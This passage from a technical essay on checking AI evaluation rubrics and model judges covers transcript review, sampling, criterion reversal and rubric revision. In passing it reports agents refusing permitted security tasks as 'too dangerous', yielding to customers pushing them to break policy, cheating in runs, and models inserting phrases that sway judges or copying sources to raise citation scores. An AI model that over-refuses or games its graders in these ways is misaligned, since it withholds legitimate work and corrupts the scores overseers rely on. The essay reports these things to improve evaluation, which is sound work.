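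Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. The 1,000 models that Paquin and Jain studied included only 869 distinct ones and 50 combinations of base family and size. In the Mantel-Haenszel example, if the 160 models formed groups of four and the models within each group behaved identically, they would provide only as much evidence as 40 models. The chance of seeing such a gap on a fair item would rise from about 0.02% to about 6%.

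Discrimination is especially hard to measure consistently. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between languages was 0.53 for the problems' difficulty but only 0.19 for their discrimination. A flag on one version of an item may therefore not apply to a reworded version.

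Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, because a model's ability made no difference to the result. Every model was right on most of these items, but a rubric that rejects every model's valid work would also produce no variation, so evaluators have to check separately for items that no model passes.

A more serious problem is that the overall score may contain the same fault as the item. Suppose 39 of 40 unit tests reject a format that only newer models use, which cuts those models' odds of passing each of the 39 to a quarter. A new model then has to program better than an old one to get the same total. When the method compares two models with the same total, they have equal chances on the 39 unfair tests, so it flags none of them. The new model's odds are four times as high on the one fair test, so the method flags that test as unfair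 to older models.

Researchers reduce this risk by removing flagged items from the total and repeating the analysis, as Paquin and Jain did. Dhar and colleagues instead used the quarter of items that were most stable across languages as an anchor and measured the others against it. Both remedies work only if the remaining items are fair. In the example with 39 unfair tests, the first remedy would remove the only fair test.

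If all 40 tests have the fault to the same degree, no calculation on the table of results can distinguish a rubric that is unfair to new models from one that correctly scores them lower. In the simplest item response model, the chance of passing depends only on the difference between a model's ability and the test's difficulty. Making every test harder for new models by the same amount therefore has exactly the same effect on the scores as making those models less able.

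A test can be internally consistent and still not match behaviour, as Contreras (2026) found in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He gave 25 models a questionnaire, 30 times each, about behaviours that matter for language models, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers formed five factors, which reappeared when he split the data in half, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each. Then 151 people rated how the same models behaved in ordinary conversations. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For caution, the trait that the raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded.

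## Checking the rubric against the work itself

If every item in a rubric has the same fault, evaluators cannot find it by analysing the scores. They need to examine the work itself, someone else's judgement of it, or prepared answers whose correct score they already know. Collecting this evidence takes more effort than calculating item statistics, but it can work with a single new model and often shows what has gone wrong.

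### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model did in a test, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic advises evaluators to read many of them, because a transcript can show whether the model made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. But reading is slow, reviewers get tired, and different reviewers notice different things.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for doing it more systematically:

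1. Decide what the analysis should establish. To show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, a few confirmed cases are enough, so the search should miss as few as possible. To estimate how often something happens, false alarms matter as well.
2. Check that the transcripts are complete. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke its instructions without seeing all of them.
3. Write a procedure for labelling transcripts, starting from a broad question and narrowing it while reading examples. Then compare the labels with human ones, if possible on transcripts that played no part in writing the procedure.
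4. Compare the labels with the outcomes. For example, cheating that occurs almost only in failed runs does little to inflate a score.

They applied these principles to the airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. To develop their procedure, they looked at tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker agents did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read transcripts of failed runs, along with the airline's policy and the answer key. The two models had to blame the agent if it had clearly broken the policy or ignored the customer's main request. Otherwise, the models checked whether the answer key contradicted the policy or the database, or accepted only one reading of an ambiguous request. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

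Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. Nine answer keys were inconsistent with the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the answer key gave a different date of birth from the one the agent's tools returned. Without these 25 tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose, on average, from 20.8% to 40.0%. If the remaining tasks are a fair measure, the original figure was about half what it should have been.

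On average, the agents had consistently solved about 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and 10 of those were among the 25 sound ones, so they almost never solved a faulty task five times in a row. Broken tasks would produce this result, but so would tasks that are merely hard. Because the search began partly with tasks that agents rarely solved, removing the ones judged faulty would have raised the score even if some were sound. The corrected figure therefore depends on the human verdicts. A separate review by Amazon AGI supports most of them, since it flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones.

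The two model judges were better at identifying possibly faulty tasks than at determining which were actually faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that people considered faulty, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers checked the tasks after the models had produced an initial list.

This procedure examined only failed runs, so it could not find weak work that had passed. Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents that their scores don't show. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores for solving tasks five times in a row, but in the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

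### Sampling passes as well as failures

Evaluators can rarely read every transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), suggests looking where problems are likely, such as in runs that barely passed or failed, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In the guide's example, agents did unexpectedly badly on security puzzles. Reading some low-scoring runs showed that the agents had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these refusals, because models refuse in many ways.

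Targeted reading can find problems, but it can't show how common they are. For that, evaluators need a random sample of passes and another of failures. They should mix the two and ask someone who knows the task to judge each output without seeing its score, since a reviewer who knows that an output failed may look for a reason to agree.

If a share r of all failures are wrong rejections, the chance that a random sample of n failures contains none is

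(1 − r)ⁿ

If 5% of failures were wrong rejections, a random sample of 60 failures would have a 4.6% chance of containing none. So if reviewers find no wrong rejections in 60 sampled failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. To lower that bound to 1%, they would need a sample of about 300 with no wrong rejections.

Reviewers need to sample both passes and failures because false acceptances raise the score and false rejections lower it. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 outputs pass and 1,000 fail. Reviewers read 60 of each and find 3 bad outputs among the passes and 12 good ones among the failures. These error rates of 5% and 20% suggest about 450 false acceptances and 200 false rejections. The best estimate of the true success rate is (9,000 − 450 + 200) / 10,000, or 87.5%. An evaluator who read only the failures would have raised the score from 90% to 92% instead of lowering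 it.

Finding no wrong rejections in a sample is weaker evidence if reviewers overlook some of them. If reviewers notice only half, finding none in 60 failures is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. A sample can also miss rare behaviour. If one failure in 50 involves a new kind of solution, a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of containing none. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling rare but important categories more heavily, but this helps only with categories that somebody has already identified.

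### Letting graders say that nothing fits

New kinds of output are easier to notice if graders can report them. Anthropic recommends allowing a model judge to answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, so that it doesn't invent a verdict. A grader may also understand an output but find that no available label describes it. For these cases, Dubois and colleagues suggest an "other" category, with an explanation each time. Evaluators should keep the two answers separate, because missing information and missing labels need different remedies.

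Without a category for work that fits none of the labels, graders have to force unusual work into one that doesn't fit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studies how six models respond to requests that have no single correct answer. If a user asks for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, for example, the model's response could count as compliance, disavowal or redirection, depending on who reads it. Five model judges label each response, and the most common label wins. Ties go to the label that comes first alphabetically. Every response therefore gets a label, but a tie might be a sign that the labels don't fit the response, and the final label doesn't show that there was one.

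Evaluators should read what lands in the open category before deciding how to sort it. They can group similar cases, describe what each group has in common, and test the descriptions on new cases. *From Behavior to Mechanism* developed its labels in a similar way. The researchers collected the six models' responses to 20 requests in each category and read them twice, with different authors each time and no fixed set of labels. The share of outputs in the open category is also useful to track. If it rises from 1% for an older model to 8% for a newer one, the rubric probably needs attention.

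An open category doesn't catch outputs that a grader confidently misjudges. The unit test that expects "5.5", for example, rejects "11/2" without flagging it as uncertain. Evaluators can partly solve this by having the program record wrong numbers and unexpected formats separately. Model judges may also overuse the category when a decision is difficult, so someone should check it for ordinary outputs.

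### Comparing scores with an outside check

Experts can provide an outside check by judging each piece of work as a whole, as the software maintainers did for SWE-bench Verified, or by choosing the better of two outputs. Evaluators can sometimes wait for later results, such as whether a program kept working after people started using it. These are the hardest to dispute, but they arrive late and depend on more than the quality of the work.

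A simple version is to add a question to an ordinary grading exercise. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two outside raters scored 191 chatbot replies with a rubric. They also answered a question that didn't use the rubric, "Did the chatbot prioritise being nice over being useful?", and rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 3. This adds little work, but raters who have just applied a rubric may still have its criteria in mind when they answer the extra question, so it would be safer to ask different people.

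Examining the cases where a rubric and an outside check disagree is more useful than measuring their overall agreement. Suppose experts approve 30 median functions that the rubric rejected, and 25 of those functions return fractions. The fractions are then fairly clearly the cause of most of the disagreement, even if the rubric and the experts agree on 97% of all outputs. Evaluators can sort disagreements by direction (whether the rubric was harsher or more lenient) and by features such as format, length, method and the model's age.

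Human raters and a model judge may also disagree about how two criteria relate to each other. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people and a model judge rated 73 replies for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Low sycophancy and refusal had a correlation of 0.71 in the people's ratings, which suggests they treated the two as closely related. In the judge's ratings, the correlation was 0.07.

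The outside check doesn't settle who was right. If the rubric's authors meant sycophancy and refusal to be separate, the five human raters may have confused them. The raters also knew the study's hypotheses. On a larger sample, three other model judges gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.41, which supports treating the two as distinct but related.

### When disagreement is not an error

Sometimes more than one rating is reasonable. The same remark can be an insult in one culture and a joke in another, and readers can disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to check model judges in such cases.

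Evaluators usually ask each person to choose one rating, treat the majority choice as correct and measure how often the judge agrees with it. Asking for only one rating loses information about people who think two ratings are acceptable.

| View of the comment | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 80 |
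| Choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 60 | 60 |

The votes are identical, 60 to 40. But a judge that answers "not toxic" contradicts 60 people about comment A and only 20 about comment B. Guerdan and colleagues describe how the votes arise with the equation

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of people who hold each view, and E describes careless mistakes. F describes which rating people choose when they find several acceptable, and O is the resulting share of votes for each rating. In the example nobody makes careless mistakes, so E changes nothing, and F splits the 80 undecided people into two groups of 40. The researchers prove that, even without careless mistakes, one can't infer the views from the votes unless the ratings distinguish every view. In this example, adding a third rating, "maybe", for people who accept both would be enough.

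In simulations, adding the missing option let evaluators choose judges as well with one human rating per item as they otherwise could with three. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by the usual method, which measures agreement on a single rating, performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by a method that allows several ratings.

To apply this to a rubric, evaluators should ask outside reviewers which verdict they would give and whether the rubric's verdict is also defensible. A disagreement is good evidence of misfit when reviewers say the rubric's verdict is not defensible, especially when such cases share a feature. For the airline upgrade, many reviewers would probably find both verdicts defensible, so a disagreement there would be weak evidence. The second question needs some care in factual cases, because a reviewer who isn't sure whether a proof is valid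 may call both verdicts reasonable, although only one is correct.

### Prepared answers

Evaluators can avoid disputes about the right verdict by writing answers whose correct verdict they already know. Anthropic recommends preparing a reference solution for each task, which is a working output that passes every grader. This confirms that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one good answer.

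Evaluators also need other answers to look for misfit. One should be valid but unusual, such as a median function that returns a fraction or finds the middle values without sorting the list. If the rubric rejects it, they have found a false rejection without waiting for a model to produce such an answer. Another should be polished but empty, such as a well-organised page about medians with no working function. If it scores well, the rubric gives too much weight to presentation.

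In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Every answer included some of the claims and often replaced a missing one with a sentence on the same topic that said something else. Zhu made these wrong sentences resemble the right ones because an earlier, easier version had produced almost no errors.

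Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers. It rejected 0.1% of the claims that were present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five.

An evaluator who looked only at the consistency of the verdicts could not have distinguished the judge from a perfect one. Zhu measured that consistency with KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, and got 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

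Prepared answers can only test for problems that somebody has thought of. If the people who wrote the rubric never imagined a function that returns fractions, they are unlikely to write one as a test. Other people may think of cases they missed, and so may a new model told to solve the task in an unusual way, though somebody still has to confirm that the model's solutions are valid.

### Reversing a criterion

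When a model judge gives the wrong verdict, the error may come from the rubric or the judge. Reversing a criterion helps to show which. If "tells the user to see a doctor" becomes "does not tell the user to see a doctor", the correct verdict for the same answer must change, even if the criterion is a poor measure of medical quality. A judge that gives the same verdict both times is not applying the criterion, and a better rubric would not fix that.

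Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. They had a language model reverse the criteria and checked the results by hand. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assessed answers from Gemma and LLaMA. It correctly changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the Gemma answers and 32.2% of the LLaMA answers, compared with the 50% expected if every verdict were a coin toss.

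The judge did worse than a coin flip because it usually answered "not met". It gave this verdict on both the original criterion and its reverse for 82.4% of the Gemma answers and 64.7% of the LLaMA answers.

Some of those pairs of verdicts may have been correct. If the original criterion is "gives the correct dose" and the reversed one is "gives an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose meets neither. The researchers confirmed that the intended meaning had been reversed, but that doesn't guarantee that every answer would meet exactly one of the two criteria. Evaluators who repeat the test should use exact negations.

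A second experiment makes it unlikely that the wording explains everything. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and had a model write one answer that met it and one that did not. The judge told them apart in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. Guessing would give 25% for each, so this judge was only slightly better than chance. More capable judges may do much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the wrong verdict on fewer than 5% of the claims in Zhu's test.

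A judge that passes the reversal test can still apply a bad rubric faithfully. If its scores keep differing from a good outside check on one kind of output, the rubric is a more likely cause than the judge.

### Automated criticism of rubrics

Language models can also criticise a rubric directly. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) provides a list of eight faults for this purpose. Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed an initial list. The experts then labelled more rubrics and revised the list until they found no new kinds of fault. They examined 85 rubrics in all, from five collections, two written by people and three generated by models. The table gives the share of rubrics with each fault in the final round.

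| Fault | Meaning | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words like "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one item without partial credit | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check but gives no answer or way to verify it | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong goal or adds needlessly strict requirements | 63.2% | 20.0% |
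| Missing criteria | Has no item for something the task requires | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | Makes a top score easy to get without good work | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | Counts the same thing more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |

The fourth fault is the most likely to cause false rejections. The paper gives the extreme example of a rubric that asks for five academic citations in a haiku about winter. This fault was three times as common in human-written rubrics as in synthetic ones. Human authors tend to be more specific, and a specific requirement is more likely to exclude a good answer that the author didn't foresee.

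The percentages are consistent with small samples, in which 12 of 19 human-written rubrics and 6 of 30 synthetic ones had this fault. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. The two groups also came from collections with different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The experts agreed less often about this fault than about any other.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.2 could find the faults in 50 rubrics that experts had labelled. They measured accuracy by the F1 score:

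F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's flags that are correct, and R is the share of real faults that it flags. A perfect detector scores 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 for misaligned or rigid rubrics and 0.86 for subjective ones, but 0 for hackable ones, because it didn't correctly identify any. Another detector, based on how often several model judges agreed when they used the rubric, scored 0.40 for hackable rubrics.

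The highest score is less impressive than it looks. If faults were as common in the test as in the table, a detector that called every rubric subjective would have scored about 0.85. Flagging every rubric as misaligned or rigid would have scored only about 0.54, so GPT-5.2's 0.75 on those faults reflects some ability to detect them. The researchers also set the detectors' thresholds on the same rubrics they used for testing, which probably made some scores too high.

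Models often disagree about which criteria are faulty. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) checked HealthBench Professional, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, for the eight faults. GPT-5.4 judged 65.4% of the criteria misaligned or rigid. Across five models, the share of conversations whose rubric was judged hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The average chance-corrected agreement between two models was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. The same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) when they used the criteria to grade answers.

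Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether a suspected fault affects scores by splitting criteria that combined several requirements and having the same judge regrade the same answers. Suppose a 6-point criterion covers three warning signs and is split into three criteria worth 2 points each. If the original required at least one sign, the score for an answer that mentions only one drops from 6 points to 2. If it required all three, the score for an answer that mentions two rises from 0 to 4.

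In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 19. A general change in the judge's leniency could not explain these opposite shifts. The ranking of the six models did not change. The results do not show that the original criteria were wrong, since one warning sign may be all that a patient needs to hear.

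An automated critic that reads only the task and the rubric can flag a needlessly strict requirement before any model fails because of it. But it can't detect that models have started to write fractions, or whether a missing criterion matters for the outputs they now produce. Its flags are also only weakly related to bad verdicts. In two of the synthetic collections, judges disagreed with human preferences more often when the rubric had more faults, but the correlation was only 0.16.

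### What to do first

When time is short, evaluators who use a model judge should start by reversing a few dozen criteria. This takes little work, and the other methods will reveal little about the rubric if the judge ignores the criteria. If a program does the grading, evaluators can instead run two or three valid solutions that differ from the reference through it.

The next step is to read transcripts of failed attempts, starting with tasks that the strongest recent models fail repeatedly. Many of the errors found in the audits of SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench were found this way. Ten or twenty transcripts may be enough to reveal a fault that affects many tasks. Evaluators should also read a few transcripts of passing attempts, particularly unusually quick ones.

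A blind random sample is worth the extra time if a decision depends on the level of the score and not just on finding faults. Reviewing 60 passes and 60 failures at ten minutes each takes 20 hours. Expert judgement of whole works usually costs more, so it makes sense to reserve it for high-stakes uses and for outputs on which the cheaper methods disagree.

Automated criticism needs little human time, so it can run at any point, but it is a poor reason to skip the reading. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks. Checking only those would have meant reading 30% fewer tasks but missing two of the 25 faulty ones.

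## Revising a rubric without losing comparability

When evaluators revise a rubric because it scores some outputs wrongly, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Evaluators who have already seen the results can also end up fitting the rubric to them. Before revising it, they should check that the outputs have changed, and not just their own idea of a good output.

### Criteria drift

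Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They gave nine practitioners with experience building products on language models up to 40 minutes to assemble yes-or-no checks for a set of GPT-3.5 Turbo outputs while thinking aloud. For each of 100 tweets, the model had picked out up to three well-known people or things and described each in a sentence. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and chooses the version of each check that best matches those marks.

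Five of the nine participants wanted to add or reinterpret criteria as they graded. For example, two at first failed any output containing an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it".

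Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging some outputs. More time would not necessarily have let the participants finish, the researchers argue, because the criteria were adapting to the model's behaviour and new behaviour could change them again, much as new cases keep refining a court's standards.

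The study is good evidence that people revise their criteria, but weaker evidence that they always must. It had only nine participants, who mostly worked on a task the researchers had chosen, and people may have firmer criteria for their own products. Some criteria are also set externally, such as a website's limit on post length.

In the proper-noun example, it is hard to tell whether changing "all" to "most" corrected the rubric or lowered the standard, because that depends on how the entries are used. If they go into a database that accepts only proper nouns, "most" is too lenient, and the participants had got used to the model's mistakes. But "all" was too strict if a reader just wants to know what a tweet is about.

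Criteria drift, a change in the grader's own standard, can also look like misfit. Suppose a programmer agrees with a rubric on 95 of 100 old functions that compute a median in January, but on only 80 of 100 new ones in June. To find out why, she should regrade the old functions in June, unlabelled and mixed with the new ones. If she agrees with the rubric on about 95 of the old functions, the new outputs are the likely cause. If she agrees on only 80, her standard has changed. If it changed because she learned something important after January, the rubric was already missing that when it scored the old outputs.

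A grader's criteria can change even when their grades stay consistent. One participant twice gave an output a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier marks.

### The case for fixed rubrics and the case for changing ones

People who favour fixed rubrics want every output to face the same standard. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a survey of how to grade written legal answers, that German examination law lets examiners set their own standards for a task but requires them to apply those standards to every script alike. Some developers of model judges enforce this consistency with software. Chen and colleagues describe one such method, RULERS, which turns the criteria into a numbered version that nobody can edit.

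A fixed rubric also protects against favouritism. Someone who revises a rubric after seeing the outputs can often tell which model will benefit, as when Anthropic corrected the airline tasks and its own newest model gained the most. This matters even when the revisions are reasonable. Suppose ten possible revisions are equally defensible, and each changes the gap between two models by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who picks the revision that most helps its own model will gain about 3 points on average.

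On the other side, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that nobody can foresee everything a model will do. During training, models have learned to insert sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often lead a model judge to rate the advice as relevant. A fixed rubric also gives no credit for unexpected merits. If the only criterion for a chemistry answer is that it mentions limewater turning milky, an answer gains nothing by adding that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Chen and colleagues give saturation as another reason to change a rubric.

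These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the people making them often want scores for different purposes. People who run benchmarks need scores that can compare models across months or years, while people who train models only need scores that identify the best of several answers to the same question.

### How OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu change criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a human-written rubric for each question. Each training step then works as follows:

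1. The current model writes eight answers, and a comparison model writes another eight. The comparison model is either the original model or a version from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, reads the answers in pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the current model's answers on the human-written and new criteria together, and the training program updates the model.

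The researchers support this with a theorem. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, the error in the direction of training is at most a constant times the total weight of the omitted criteria. Adding a true criterion with the right weight therefore lowers this limit. But o3-mini can also add a criterion unrelated to quality, which creates an error that the theorem doesn't cover.

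Rezaei and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table compares training on human-written rubrics alone with training using the version of OnlineRubrics that uses the previous step for comparison.

| Test | Human-written rubrics only | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, score on fixed human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Expert questions, score on fixed human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 41.5 |
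| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |

In AlpacaEval, a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model. The win rate rose by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after an adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers, so length may explain much of the gain. Scores on the fixed rubrics improved by about 2 points. Still, new criteria based on the answers worked better than adding the same general criteria to every question. The general criteria gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 44.4.

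In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing criteria to train a small model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model writes initial criteria from the results. These criteria usually stay in place throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads several new answers and adds positive criteria, which reward strengths or facts the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria, which penalise bad habits such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The program then removes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of the others, choosing those whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

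This ranking favours criteria that separate the current answers, which are not always the most important ones. Suppose half of 16 answers use headings and one invents a source. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a yes-or-no criterion about headings and 0.24 for one about invented sources, so the program would drop the criterion about invented sources first. The permanent criteria give some protection against this.

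On four benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics, this stage of training raised the model's average score from 53.9 to 65.6. The changing criteria probably account for only a small part of that gain, because when Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, the average on three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower, although the gap grew as training went on.

### Why scores from different versions are not comparable

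Both teams measured progress with rubrics that did not change during training. They had to, because both methods calculate a training score as

score = Σ w_k g_k / Σ (positive w_k)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is the grade on it, from 0 to 1. If an answer meets criteria worth 8 points out of 10, it scores 0.8. If the rubric then gains a 10-point criterion that the answer fails, the same answer scores 8/20, or 0.4. The added criterion does no harm in training, because the program compares each answer only with other answers to the same question at the same step. But a chart of these scores over time would show a drop even though the answers had not got worse.

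Chen and colleagues warn that when a rubric keeps changing, an apparent improvement may come from the new standard rather than a more capable model. They suggest keeping a stable core of criteria, such as factual accuracy and safety, and changing only the detailed items for each task. They acknowledge that nobody has a well-founded method for deciding which criteria belong in the core.

Evaluators can see how much a revision matters by scoring both old and new outputs with both versions of the rubric.

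| | Old rubric | New rubric | Change due to the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| New outputs | 72 | 86 | +14 |
| Gain from old to new outputs | +2 | +12 | |

A developer who published a score of 70 last year and 86 this year would appear to have gained 16 points. The old outputs would also have gained four of those points from the revision. The new model is 2 points better under the old rubric and 12 points better under the revised one.

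The same table can have two explanations. Suppose the scores show how many of 100 median functions pass, and the new rubric passes everything the old one passed. In the first case, the new rubric also accepts exact fractions, which the new model uses more often. The additional functions are correct, so the old rubric wrongly failed them. In the second case, somebody liked the new model's neat summaries of test results and wrote a rubric that passes any function with such a summary. The additional functions don't work, so the revision only fits the rubric to the new model's style.

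An outside check can distinguish the two cases, but further calculation on these four scores can't. The rubrics disagree about only 18 functions, 4 old and 14 new, so a programmer could test all of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Disputed functions that work | Corrected old score | Corrected new score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 74 | 86 | +12 |
| None | 70 | 72 | +2 |
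| 3 of the 4 old and 5 of the 14 new | 73 | 77 | +4 |
| All 4 old and none of the new | 74 | 72 | −2 |

As the last row shows, the true value can fall outside the range between the two original estimates. The programmer should also test a random sample of the functions on which the rubrics agree, because both could be wrong. If the dispute is about what the rubric should measure, as in the airline booking case, no test can settle it, so somebody has to choose a standard and state that choice.

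Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, rescored old outputs in a study of emotional support. With their original seven-criterion rubric, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10, for knowing when not to give advice. They then expanded the rubric to eleven criteria with the help of a language model and rescored the same answers, and the difference was 2.53 points. Because they never reworded the criterion about advice, the test shows that the result doesn't depend on which other criteria are in the rubric, but not that it would hold if that criterion were defined differently.

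### Versions, anchors and rules for revision

Every published score should name the version of the rubric that produced it. *LH-Bench* (2026) does this and explains what changed between an earlier version, with eight criteria written by a language model, and a later one, with four written by experts. The experts preferred questions that a transcript can answer, such as whether the agent created a certain file before it wrote any components, over questions such as whether it showed good planning. After such a large change, it is best to treat the two versions as different tests.

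Nagl also recommends recording the judge's version and prompts, and the reason for every human change to a grade. If an examiner finds a defect in the rubric while grading, the examiner corrects it in a new version and regrades every script that the defect affected. For AI evaluation, this means keeping old outputs so that evaluators can rescore them. They can't add a fixed number of points to the old scores, since the same revision may add 4 points to one model's score and 14 to another's. If the old outputs no longer exist, it is better to start a new series of scores.

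Anchor outputs, stored examples with agreed scores, help show whether the grader has changed. The scoring instructions in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) describe such a set for school essays, usually with two or three examples at each score. The examples are typical and uncontroversial, and only authorised staff can change their scores. In high-stakes exams, organisers also hide scripts with known scores among the others to catch graders who are becoming stricter or more lenient.

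Typical anchors are good for detecting a change in the grader, but they provide little information about unusual work. Evaluators who revise a rubric also need unusual examples, and should write down beforehand how each score may change. Nagl proposes such rules for variants of a single answer: padding must not raise the score, a paraphrase must not change it, and removing a decisive reason must lower it. If a revision meant to accept fractions also raises the score of a padded answer, it has had an unintended effect.

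Setting the rules for revision in advance makes it harder to choose a change because it helps a favoured model. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to rubrics that score how agents use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. One model reads some of the agents' runs and proposes small changes to the rubric. It has no access to the runs set aside for testing, and it can't approve its own changes or delete critical steps. The system accepts a change only if it improves the rubric on the set-aside runs and passes all of a set of strict checks. A program outside the rubric still decides whether the agent completed the task. The revised rubrics covered 83.7% of the key points that people had identified, up from 71.6%.

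The ban on deleting critical steps prevents a developer from quietly removing a requirement that its model fails. But it would also preserve a bad requirement, such as a test that accepts only "5.5", if the original authors had marked it critical. The rules therefore need an exception for criteria that an outside check has shown to be wrong.

*AdaptEvo* (2026), which describes a method for training agents with imperfect feedback, keeps the rubric's dimensions and weights fixed and changes only the scoring instructions. The researchers tried 19 possible checks on 140 cases and compared how much the scores varied between outputs with how much they varied when the judge rescored the same output. They tested the selected checks on another 140 cases before adding them. This is a sensible way to reject noisy checks, but the first round used no reference labels or human explanations, so a check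 that reliably measured length could have passed that round.

The rules should also cover weights. Nagl distinguishes between helping a judge apply the criteria better and adjusting the criteria's weights until the scores match human grades. Adjusting the weights changes the standard, so the examiner has to approve it.

### Separate paths for other good solutions

Evaluators can sometimes add a new solution to a rubric without changing how it scores the old one. In German law exams, an examiner must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong. Nagl therefore proposes separate paths through the rubric. If question B arises only when the answer to question A is yes, a candidate who gives good reasons for answering no shouldn't lose marks for leaving out B. If the candidate is wrong about A, the examiner judges the later steps against the candidate's own answer to A, so that one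 mistake doesn't count twice.

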